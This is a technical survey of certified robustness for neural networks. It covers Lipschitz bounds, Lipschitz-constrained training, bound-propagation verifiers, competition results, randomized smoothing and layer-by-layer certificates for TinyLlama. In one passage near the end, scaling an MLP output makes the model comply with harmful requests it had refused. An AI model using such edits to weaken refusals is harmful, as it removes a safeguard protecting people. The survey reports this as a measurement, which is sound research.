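Every network made of weight matrices and ReLUs has a finite Lipschitz constant, however large. Standard dot-product attention does not, because it multiplies its inputs with one another. An example with three positions and one number per position is enough to show this. Let the numbers be x, t and −t, and let all the head's weights be 1. The first position gives each position a score equal to x times that position's number, and its output is

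(x·e^(x²) + t·e^(xt) − t·e^(−xt)) / (e^(x²) + e^(xt) + e^(−xt)).

At x = 0, the three positions get equal weight and the output is 0. A small increase in x shifts weight from −t to t, and the slope of the output at x = 0 is (2t² + 1)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100. Since t can be arbitrarily large, no single Lipschitz constant L works for all inputs.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if no input vector is longer than R, but the constant can grow with R². In a transformer, the normalization before each attention layer limits the length of the input vectors. RMSNorm without its learned scale factors limits each vector's length to √d, where d is the width, so R² is 4,096 for a width of 4,096.

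But normalization also has a large Lipschitz constant. To avoid dividing by zero, RMSNorm adds a small number, often 10⁻⁵, to the mean square before taking the root. With that value, it multiplies differences between inputs near the zero vector by 1/√10⁻⁵, or about 316. A 32-layer transformer has 64 attention and MLP steps, each with its own normalization and skip connection. Even if everything after the normalization in each step had a constant of 1, each step would multiply the bound by 1 + 316, giving a product of about 10¹⁶⁰.

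A local bound can exclude vectors near zero. If the root mean square of the residual stream is at least 1 throughout the region, normalization has a constant of at most 1, and each step contributes a factor of 1 + 1 = 2. Over 64 steps the product is still 2⁶⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. The skip connections cause this growth, because a layer-by-layer bound covers the case where every step adds its change in the same direction as the change already present. A much tighter local bound requires tracking changes through several layers together, as the Jacobian method does for ReLU networks.

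For a language model, even a much smaller Lipschitz constant may not give a useful certificate. Users change a prompt by replacing whole tokens, and a certificate covers a replacement only if its radius is larger than the fixed distance between the two tokens' embeddings.

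## Networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant

Ordinary training increases the lead of the correct score but does not limit how steeply the scores change. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the result with one CIFAR-10 photograph. On an ordinary classifier, the correct score leads by 10.2, yet a change of length 0.07 overturns the prediction, so even the tightest bound could not certify a larger radius. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of 0.24 for the same photograph.

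A small Lipschitz constant is not informative by itself. Dividing all of a network's scores by 1,000 divides its Lipschitz constant L by 1,000, but it divides the lead m by the same factor, so the certified radius m/(√2·L) stays the same. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε.

### Layers with a constant of 1

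If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the network, by the product bound. Spectral normalization achieves this for a weight matrix by dividing it by its largest singular value. It also shrinks the other directions: singular values of 10 and 0.1 become 1 and 0.01. After several such layers, little may remain of the differences between inputs. Orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values are 1, and the product bound for a stack of them is exact. There are three common ways to keep a matrix W orthogonal during training:

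- Add a penalty proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss. This brings W close to orthogonal but guarantees nothing exact.
- Compute W from unconstrained parameters θ, for example as exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal. For a 2 × 2 matrix, this is a rotation, and training adjusts the angle.
- Start from an orthogonal matrix and multiply it by a small rotation at each step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use this method, with a cheap approximation of the rotation and a correction after each pass through the data.

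ReLU has a constant of 1 but wastes some of the permitted slope. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the product bound for this network is 2, and scaling it down to 1 leaves only |x|/2. Some designs therefore use the absolute value itself as the nonlinearity, or sort the activations in small groups. Another option is the residual layer

x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b),

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value. Its constant never exceeds 1, despite the skip connection. With W = 1 and b = 0, it gives x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, with no loss of slope.

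These layers make certificates correct, but not large. For that, the loss must also favour leads above √2·ε.

### The abstain class

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certificate into the network as an extra class, "abstain". If the network predicts class j, the score of the extra class is

max over i ≠ j of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε,

where yᵢ is the score of class i and Kᵢ an upper bound on its Lipschitz constant. This is the highest score that a rival could reach, relative to class j, if the input moved by ε. Suppose the scores are 3 and 1 and both constants are 1. For ε = 0.5, the abstain score is 1 + 2 · 0.5 = 2, so the first class wins and the prediction is certified. For ε = 1.5, the abstain score is 4, and the network abstains.

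The added class, "abstain", is never the correct label, so ordinary training penalizes every prediction that the bound cannot certify. The resulting GloRo network had a certified accuracy of 63% on MNIST for changes to the input of length up to 1.58.

The Kᵢ are global bounds, which seems wasteful, since a local constant can be much smaller. Leino and colleagues prove that this need not matter. If a classifier's local constants certify a finite set of points at radius ε, then some other classifier gives these points the same labels and certifies them with its global constant. The proof for two classes has three steps:

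1. Two certified points with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. Otherwise their midpoint would lie within ε of both and need both labels.
2. Give every input the label of the nearest point in the set. Each point in the set is then more than ε from the boundary between the labels.
3. Let the score be the distance to this boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its global constant is 1, and its size at every point in the set exceeds ε.

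The theorem shows that a global constant is no obstacle in principle, but the classifier in the proof is only a nearest-neighbour rule. It would label a new photograph by comparing its pixels with those of stored photographs, which works poorly. Leino and colleagues add that training may not find a suitable network, and that the computed bound on the constant may be loose even if the true constant is small.

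### Certified accuracy of image classifiers

In January 2026, Hu and colleagues reported the best certified accuracies to date for Lipschitz-trained networks at nearly every radius they tested. The table gives these accuracies as percentages for their largest models, with pixel values between 0 and 1. For the two CIFAR datasets, they added synthetic images to the training data.

| Dataset | Accuracy on unchanged images | Certified, ε = 0.14 | Certified, ε = 0.28 | Certified, ε = 0.42 |
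|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6 | 55.2 | 39.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5 | 35.0 | 25.9 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | 57.0 | 41.2 | – | – |

A separate ImageNet model, trained for changes of length up to 1, classified 41.0% of unchanged images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 22.4%.

These guarantees are far from vacuous, since random guessing is right only 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. But they cover only small changes to an image. A change of length 0.14 to a CIFAR-10 image could alter one colour value by 36 on a scale from 0 to 255, or all 3,072 values by about two thirds of a unit each.

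Lipschitz training lowers ordinary accuracy by an amount that depends on the dataset. Ordinary networks typically reach 95% or more on CIFAR-10 and about 80% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, ResNet-50, a 2015 design with about 25 million parameters, reaches roughly 76%, while the Lipschitz-trained model with two billion parameters reaches 57%.

The certificates also depend on correct software. The usual algorithm for finding the largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates the constant and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the original GloRo code that found exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, but attacks within that distance changed too many predictions for all of those certificates to be valid. Even a formally verified certifier can fail if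 its proof assumes exact real numbers. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples caused by rounding and presents a certifier that accounts for rounding in fully connected ReLU networks. This certifier takes milliseconds per input and loses little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10.

### Transformers with an enforced bound

According to Brau and colleagues, nobody has certified a transformer at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) tests how well transformers perform when training enforces a Lipschitz bound throughout.

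They first had to give the architecture a finite constant. They removed all normalization layers and divided GELU by 1.1289, its steepest slope. In a network of N layers, they replaced the skip connection x + block(x) with

((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x),

which has a constant of 1 if the block does. They also divided the attention scores by d instead of √d, and the head's output by 3. Attention then has a constant of at most 1, provided that no input vector has a root mean square (RMS) above 1.

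Next, they limited the weights. Muon, a recent optimizer, makes the singular values of each update nearly equal, so a step with learning rate η raises a matrix's largest singular value w by at most η. Weight decay of strength λ multiplies the matrix by 1 − λη at each step. Growth stops when the two effects balance:

w = (1 − λη)·w + η, so w = 1/λ.

With λ = 0.1, a matrix whose largest singular value starts below 10 stays below that limit. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) proves a similar limit that allows for larger initial weights and for errors in Muon's approximation. AdamW, the usual optimizer for transformers, does not limit the largest singular value of its updates in this way.

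Newhouse and colleagues also tried methods that enforce a chosen limit on the singular values more directly. Their "spectral soft cap" replaces W with V = W − αWWᵀW, then replaces V with V + αVVᵀV. The triple products cube the singular values, so the cap mainly affects large ones. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 falls to 0.973, while one of 0.1 changes by less than a thousandth of a percent. Choosing α to match Muon's step size keeps every singular value below the limit.

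A small transformer with about two million parameters and a Lipschitz constant below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline that may not have been well tuned. The team then trained models with 145 million parameters on web text. The table includes LipsFormer, an earlier design that makes every component Lipschitz but does not constrain the weights during training.

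| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Constrained | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |

The Shakespeare model predicts single characters, while the web-text model chooses among about 50,000 tokens, so their accuracies of 60% and 21% are not comparable. The web-text model with a constant below 10 had a loss of 5.05, equivalent to guessing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. Matching the baseline required both the much larger bound and four times as much training text.

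The bound of 10²⁶⁴ proves that the model has a finite Lipschitz constant, which standard attention lacks, but it is too large to certify anything about the model's behaviour. When the model's top score leads the next by 10, the certified radius is below 10⁻²⁶³. Neighbouring 64-bit floating-point numbers close to 1 are about 10⁻¹⁶ apart, so the certificate covers only the unchanged input.

Even a Lipschitz constant of 10 gives only a weak guarantee for text. Newhouse and colleagues measure changes in RMS, and an RMS change of 1 over 50,000 logits could be a change of 224 in a single logit. Replacing one token's embedding with an unrelated one changes the input by about 1.4 if both embeddings have an RMS of 1. The bound then allows one logit to change by about 3,000. The number of edited tokens is a more natural measure of distance for text, and Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 method that certifies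 classifiers using this measure.

Training was nevertheless stable, probably because stability depends on the activations that actually occur. The largest activation in a batch of 393,000 tokens was only 160, whereas the bound of 10²⁶⁴ comes from multiplying the worst cases of all layers. The limit on each weight matrix restricts how much a single layer can amplify its input. Without these limits, the same architecture diverged, so they were useful even though the bound they imply for the whole network is vacuous.

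### Training against the product bound

Many Lipschitz training methods use layers derived from LipSDP-style inequalities. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, instead add the product bound K to the loss with a weight μ. They regularly multiply μ by K/L*, where L* is the target, so the weight grows while K is above the target and shrinks once K falls below it.

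They also replace ReLU with pairs of cosines and sines. The slopes of cos x and sin x are −sin x and cos x, whose squares add up to 1, so each pair preserves small distances everywhere. No unit can be dead, and the weights replace the biases, which the product bound ignores.

On MNIST, this method had the lowest training loss at the seven highest of ten targets between 10 and 100, and CPL, one of four more elaborate methods, had the lowest at the other three. At a target of 100, the loss of Sandwich, the best of those four, was 2.5 times as high as this method's. The practical gain was small, since test accuracy was between 98.05% and 98.79% for every method and target. The advantage was clearer for autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. With a constant of at most 1, this method's training error was 12–24% below that of principal component analysis, the best linear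 compression. The other methods barely improved on principal component analysis, if at all.

### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

Once the radius ε is large enough that two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, no classifier can correctly certify both. For a fixed set of images, Leino and colleagues' theorem implies that such pairs are the only obstacle. Classifying new images robustly, however, seems to require much more data. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about five percentage points of certified accuracy.

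Limiting the Lipschitz constant also appears to reduce accuracy more on harder tasks. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) penalizes pairs of images that violate a Lipschitz limit. When the weight of the penalty rose a hundredfold, accuracy fell by only 0.4 points on MNIST, but by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 46 points on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. This is weak evidence about certified networks, because the penalty never eliminated the violations and the method gives no certificates. A better way of enforcing the limit might reduce accuracy less.

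In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) found that a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 was much less accurate than one with a constant of 32. They argue that a low constant prevents the predicted probabilities from changing sharply between nearby images of different classes. But dividing the second network's scores by 32 would give it a constant of 1 without changing any predicted class. The difference in accuracy therefore comes from how the loss function interacts with the limit on the constant, not from the limit alone.

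Other results suggest that better methods can reduce the loss of accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small CIFAR-10 networks to the same accuracy, about 45%. The network trained with AdamW had a Lipschitz bound of 7,619, while the one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2 and withstood larger attacks. On ImageNet with ε = 1, certified accuracy rose from 14.2% for an earlier model to 22.4% for LipNeXt. The gain at ε = 0.14 was smaller, from 40.7% for an earlier model with 86 million parameters and generated training images to 41.2% for a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters and no such images.

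For transformers, there is a stronger case that immature methods explain the large bounds. Predicting text requires large responses to single words, but moving a logit by 10 or 20 when an embedding moves by 1.4 does not require a Lipschitz constant anywhere near 10²⁶⁴. Newhouse and colleagues did not try existing methods for computing tighter bounds, and the small activations in their models also suggest that the bound is extremely loose.

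Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, show that a transformer can have a low Lipschitz constant and still represent smooth functions. Their attention layer subtracts a small multiple of the usual weighted average from each vector, using the same matrix for the scores and the values. This is a step of gradient descent on a convex function, and if the step is small enough, it never moves two vectors further apart while the context stays fixed. They prove that, for inputs in a bounded region, such transformers can approximate any function that outputs a single number and has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the current token and at most C in the context.

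Like universal approximation, the theorem does not limit the size of the network or show that training would find it. A language model also has tens of thousands of outputs, and Brau and colleagues know of no such result for Lipschitz networks with more than one output. The architecture guarantees only that the Lipschitz constant with respect to the context is finite. The theorem covers only transformers that already satisfy the limit C, so it provides no way to enforce that limit during training.

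## Verifying a network over a region of inputs

A Lipschitz constant limits every change in a network's output, including harmless ones. A neural network verifier checks a more specific property, that no input in a given set makes the network produce an output in a given forbidden set. If the property holds, the verifier proves it. Otherwise it should return a counterexample, an input from the set that produces a forbidden output.

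Most research concerns local robustness, where the inputs are all images that differ from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel value, and the forbidden outputs are those that give a wrong class the highest score.

### Why exact verification is hard

A ReLU network is linear once we fix which units are active. A verifier could solve a linear problem for each combination of active and inactive units, so exact answers are possible for piecewise-linear networks and properties. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) makes this point before applying verifiers to networks' internal parts. However, checking every combination is impractical for all but very small networks, because 300 units already have 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

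No known method avoids exponential time in the worst case, because the problem is NP-complete. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, credit this result to the 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, which translated logical formulas into networks. In one such translation, each logical variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and the clause "a or b or not c" becomes

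ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)),

which is 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. For each variable, two more ReLUs compute ReLU(a) − 2·ReLU(a − ½), which is 0 only at a = 0 and a = 1 and so rules out intermediate values. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these terms zero. A verifier that was always fast could therefore solve every such formula quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP.

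Individual cases can still be easy. The annual competition for verifiers includes 100 random formulas in this form, with up to 100 variables. In July 2026, four tools solved all of them (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

### From intervals to linear bounds

The leading verifiers rely on bound propagation, which in its simplest version computes an interval containing each activation's possible values. For the ramp f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) with x between 0 and 2, the first ReLU lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so this method bounds the output by [−1, 2], while the true range is [0, 1]. As in the opening section, the bound is loose because the method doesn't account for both units receiving the same x.

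Splitting the region at x = 1 and keeping linear expressions recovers the exact range. Below 1, the second unit is inactive and f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1. Above 1, both units are active and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. Splitting alone is not enough, because interval arithmetic on the upper half still gives [0, 2].

Linear bound propagation, best known in a version called CROWN, often makes splitting unnecessary. If the input z of a ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, two lines enclose its output:

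λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

where λ can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN starts at the output and works backwards, replacing each uncertain ReLU with one of its two lines. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the ReLU enters with a positive coefficient and the lower line where the coefficient is negative. At the end, the bound is a linear expression in the network's input.

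For the ramp on [0, 2], the first unit is always active and equals x. The second lies between λ(x − 1) and x/2, so

x/2 ≤ f(x) ≤ x − λ(x − 1).

The lower bound is never below 0. The upper bound reaches 2 with λ = 0, but with λ = 1 it equals 1 for every x, which gives the exact range without a split. An extension called α-CROWN tunes these slopes with gradient-based optimization.

The difference between intervals and linear bounds grows quickly with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the linear bounds in a six-layer MNIST network with intervals to save memory, and the final bounds changed by more than 700.

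### Branch and bound

On the wider region from −1 to 2, both units of the ramp are uncertain, and even the best slopes bound f(x) only to [−1/3, 4/3]. Branch and bound then picks an uncertain unit and treats its two states as separate cases. If the second unit is inactive, x is at most 1 and f(x) = ReLU(x), for which the lines give [0, 1]. If it is active, x is at least 1 and f(x) = 1. In a larger network, the verifier keeps splitting undecided cases until it has proved the property in every case, finds a counterexample or runs out of time.

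In a deep network, a condition such as "this unit is inactive" does not simply shorten the range of one input. A method called β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound as a penalty term instead. Take the ramp on [0, 2] again and suppose that the second unit is inactive. Then f(x) = x, which could be as large as 2 if we ignored the condition. But the condition means that 1 − x is not negative, so

f(x) ≤ x + β(1 − x)

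for every β ≥ 0, and β = 1 gives a bound of 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN optimizes the slopes and penalties together and bounds thousands of cases at once on a GPU.

### What verifiers could prove in 2026

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. α,β-CROWN won, as it had every year from 2021 to 2024. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182 others, answering 94% of the questions. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 92%. As in 2025, the best tools combined linear bounds with branch and bound on GPUs. The table gives some of α,β-CROWN's results.

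| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifiers of sentence embeddings | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
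| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but some of the questions about it allow only a single pixel to change. The CIFAR-100 and transformer questions leave out images that simple linear bounds can verify, so the shares solved understate how many ordinary images can be verified.

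Branching helps a lot on the collision-avoidance networks. A deliberately simple entrant, which searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never branches, proved only 54 of the 139 true properties. Verifying a property could take days when researchers first verified these networks, but α,β-CROWN now often takes about two seconds.

The competition can detect a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. The verifier ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer questions, while no other tool reported more than 123. That benchmark excludes most images with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would probably go undetected. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Another benchmark contains counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find, and α,β-CROWN's only incorrect answer in the main track was on that benchmark.

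### The distance to language models

The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and use batch normalization in place of layer normalization. Batch normalization is much easier to bound because it is a fixed linear step once training ends.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, went furthest with language models. They tested whether GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, keeps the same most likely next token when every entry of the prompt's embeddings can change by up to 0.002. Their method certified 45 of 50 prompts when it compared only the 20 leading tokens, and 20 when it compared the whole vocabulary.

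The method estimates an error term from samples and then doubles it for safety, so these certificates are not full proofs, although the paper calls its certificates sound. Attacks found no counterexamples to them. But by the paper's calibration, a change of 0.002 is at most about 7% of the way to the nearest other token, so the region contains no text other than the original prompt. For a user who can change only the text, the certificate gives no more information than running the model once.

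Ladner and Althoff (2026) also report in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to a full language model. Ladner and Althoff construct a separate set of activations at each layer instead of propagating one set through the whole network. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) certifies models that read sequences, but uses only networks with two layers of width 64.

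Memory is one obstacle to verifying large networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin needed 27 gigabytes to bound a network with a single wide hidden layer, whose weights take up only 4 gigabytes. Splitting the work between two GPUs halved the memory per GPU, but deployed language models are orders of magnitude larger than this network and have many layers.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Whether a network is easy to verify depends on its weights, not only on the function it computes. The ramp can also be written as

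f(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)).

For x between 0 and 2, the inner ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so plain interval arithmetic gives exactly [0, 1]. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a theorem that extends universal approximation by showing that the approximating network can also have tight interval bounds. However, the known construction is probably exponentially large. Networks can also be rewritten into equivalent ones that are harder to verify, as one competition benchmark does.

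Certified training aims to produce networks that are easy to verify. Each training step computes a lower bound on the correct class's score and upper bounds on the other scores over the region, then uses these worst-case scores to compute the loss. The networks in another competition benchmark were trained on a combination of this loss and the ordinary loss on images altered by an attack.

For CIFAR-10 and pixel changes of up to 2/255, one of these networks classified 83.5% of unchanged images correctly, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Ordinary networks classify 95% or more of unchanged images correctly, so these networks are much less accurate.

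Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. A wider network trained for 2/255 had a higher ordinary accuracy, 85.4%, but a certified accuracy of only 60.3%. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of the images for the wider network and 6.6% for the narrower one. The wider network could be the more robust of the two, since up to 74.6% of its predictions may be safe.

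### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives certificates for networks of any size because it does not use their weights. The standard version, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, runs the classifier on each copy, and returns the most common class. If this class has probability p > ½, no change to the image of Euclidean length below

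r = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.99), for example, is about 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.58.

The proof considers the worst possible classifier. Moving the image by r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. Among all regions that contain a share p of the original cloud, the share drops most for a half-space that the cloud moves directly away from. It drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above ½ as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

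In 2019 smoothing certified 49% of ImageNet test images for changes of length up to 0.5. The two-billion-parameter Lipschitz-trained network from 2026 reached 41.2% for changes of length up to only 0.14. But smoothing typically needs 100,000 runs per image, and p is known only with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ.

The certificate applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the original network. The network could misclassify the noise-free photograph, or change its answer after a tiny alteration, without affecting the certificate. Anyone who wants the guarantee therefore has to classify inputs by the vote. The theorem holds for every classifier, so the measured p is the certificate's only information about a particular one.

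### Which properties are worth proving

People rarely care about just a small ball around an input. One competition benchmark allows a robot's camera to move by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 properties, but a working robot's camera moves much further.

Some benchmarks define more meaningful regions. In one, a generative network produces sheared versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier checks the generator and the classifier together. α,β-CROWN settled all 72 of the benchmark's questions, but its proofs cover only the distortions that the generator can produce.

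The sentence classifiers in the table decide, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. For each sentence, the benchmark uses the smallest box that contains the embedding vectors of a set of generated paraphrases. α,β-CROWN refuted 61% of the properties, even though the classifiers had been trained with attacks within these boxes. A counterexample may be a vector that no sentence produces, and the box may exclude other paraphrases. The proofs also don't cover the much larger language model that computes the embeddings.

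For a general-purpose language model, the forbidden outputs are the harder part to define, because nobody has a formula that separates harmful from harmless text. One could forbid every output that a second network classifies as harmful, but the proof would then inherit that network's mistakes. Requiring stable outputs instead would not solve this problem. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed a model's next-token prediction in 21% of cases, and some of these changes may be appropriate.

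Researchers who verify controllers can reply that their properties are clear and their networks have few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. One of the original properties forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Here the region is a range of physical situations, and the 47 counterexamples in the table are situations where a network violates its specification.

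Some control properties cover every state in a bounded state space. One benchmark tests whether a neural safety certificate is correct throughout that space, including whether a system that starts in the certified safe set always stays there. α,β-CROWN proved six of the twelve cases and refuted the other six. In another benchmark, it proved 68 of 80 stability properties for a simulated quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) and refuted the rest. However, the verified system includes a small network trained to approximate the quadrotor's physics, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as that approximation is accurate.

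### Rounding and checkable proofs

Most verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In real arithmetic, the ramp equals 1 for every x above 1. But in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, subtracting 1 from 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, so the computed output for that x is 0. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, can account for rounding when it runs on a CPU.

Rounding also makes it harder to judge counterexamples. The 2026 rules require the input to lie exactly within the region but allow an error of up to 0.0001 in the output conditions. A counterexample that needs this allowance earns full points but does not count as evidence against another tool's proof. Even so, Ladner and colleagues note that the software that runs the network can affect how borderline cases are classified.

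Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a bare "proved" requires trust in thousands of lines of code. Proof-producing verifiers therefore also output a record that a much simpler program can check. For the claim that the ramp stays below 1.5 on [0, 2], the record could list two cases:

- If x ≤ 1, then f(x) = x. An output of at least 1.5 would require x ≥ 1.5, which contradicts x ≤ 1.
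- If x ≥ 1, then f(x) = 1, which is less than 1.5.

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region and that the arithmetic in each is correct. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose the split. For large networks, the record may contain a huge number of cases. The competition does not yet require such proofs, but its organizers call them a long-term goal.

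## Composing layer-by-layer certificates

Verifiers cannot yet analyse a whole language model at once, so an alternative is to certify each layer or block separately and combine the certificates. Combining them is mathematically easy, but each certificate passes only limited information to the next, so the combined bound can be far larger than the true error.

### The composition theorem

Suppose that a network applies the blocks B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ in order, and that we replace each block Bᵢ with a substitute B̂ᵢ, for example a simplified version that a person can understand. Suppose also that two things hold for every block:

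- On every input, the outputs of Bᵢ and B̂ᵢ differ by at most eᵢ.
- Both Bᵢ and B̂ᵢ have a Lipschitz constant of at most Lᵢ.

Let dᵢ be the distance between the two networks' activations after block i. Both networks start from the same input, so d₀ = 0. If x is the original network's activation before block i and x̂ the substitute network's, then

‖B̂ᵢ(x̂) − Bᵢ(x)‖ ≤ ‖B̂ᵢ(x̂) − B̂ᵢ(x)‖ + ‖B̂ᵢ(x) − Bᵢ(x)‖,

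and therefore dᵢ ≤ Lᵢ·dᵢ₋₁ + eᵢ. Each block amplifies the error it inherits and adds its own. For three blocks, the total is at most e₁L₂L₃ + e₂L₃ + e₃, and in general

total error ≤ Σ eᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ ⋯ Lₙ.

The Lipschitz constants largely determine whether this bound is useful. Suppose 22 blocks each err by 0.01. If every constant is 0.9, the bound stays below 0.1 for any number of blocks. If every constant is 1, the bound is the sum of the errors, 0.22. If every constant is 2, the bound is about 42,000.

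The theorem therefore works well for contractive blocks, whose constants are below 1, and for networks whose training keeps every layer's constant at 1, but ordinary transformers fit neither case.

### BlockCert

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) proves this theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs, and applies it to TinyLlama, a chat model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks. For each block, the method produces a substitute and a certificate, which is a file that records the substitute's error on a set of prompts. The file also contains digital fingerprints of the weights, so that anyone can repeat the measurement on the same files. The table gives the values for the five blocks reported in detail.

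| Block | Error | Attention constant | MLP constant | Block constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 570 | 1,100 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 1,300 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 120 | 1,500 | 180,000 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 100 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 260 | 1,900 | 490,000 |

Andric does not print the resulting bound for the whole model, but we can estimate it by assuming that the other 17 blocks resemble these five. Even if every later block had the smallest constant in the table, the error of the first block alone would contribute

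0.002 × 160,000²¹ ≈ 4 × 10¹⁰⁶.

When Andric ran the original and substitute models side by side, the largest difference at any block and token was 2.13. The bound is also far above the trivial limit of about 90. TinyLlama's final normalization gives every vector a length of about 45, before the learned scale factors, so two such vectors can be at most about 90 apart.

Another experiment in the paper shows how much the blocks amplify a change in practice. Andric multiplied the output of the MLP in block 15 by 0.33, which made the model refuse 3 of 12 harmful requests instead of none. The edit changed the output of block 15 by up to 4.26 and the model's final activations by up to 42.23, a tenfold amplification over the six remaining blocks, or about 1.5 per block. With a constant of 160,000 per block, the theorem would allow a final change of 7 × 10³¹. The tenfold figure comes from one edit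 and 24 prompts, so it is not an upper bound, but the change the theorem allows is about 30 orders of magnitude larger than the measured one.

### Do the hypotheses hold for TinyLlama?

The theorem is correct. Whether it applies to TinyLlama depends on the errors and constants that go into it.

The theorem requires an error bound for all inputs, but Andric measured the errors on only ten prompts, with 251 tokens in total. The proof uses the bound only at activations that the original model produces, so measured errors could be enough for those ten prompts. However, the theorem is unnecessary for those prompts because one can run both models and compare them.

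The errors in the table also look like averages, although the paper labels them as worst cases. They match figures that the paper elsewhere calls mean errors. The value for block 5 is 0.0066, yet about 5% of its tokens had errors above the paper's suggested tolerance of 0.01. This hardly affects the conclusion, since errors a hundred times larger would only raise the bound from about 10¹⁰⁶ to 10¹⁰⁸.

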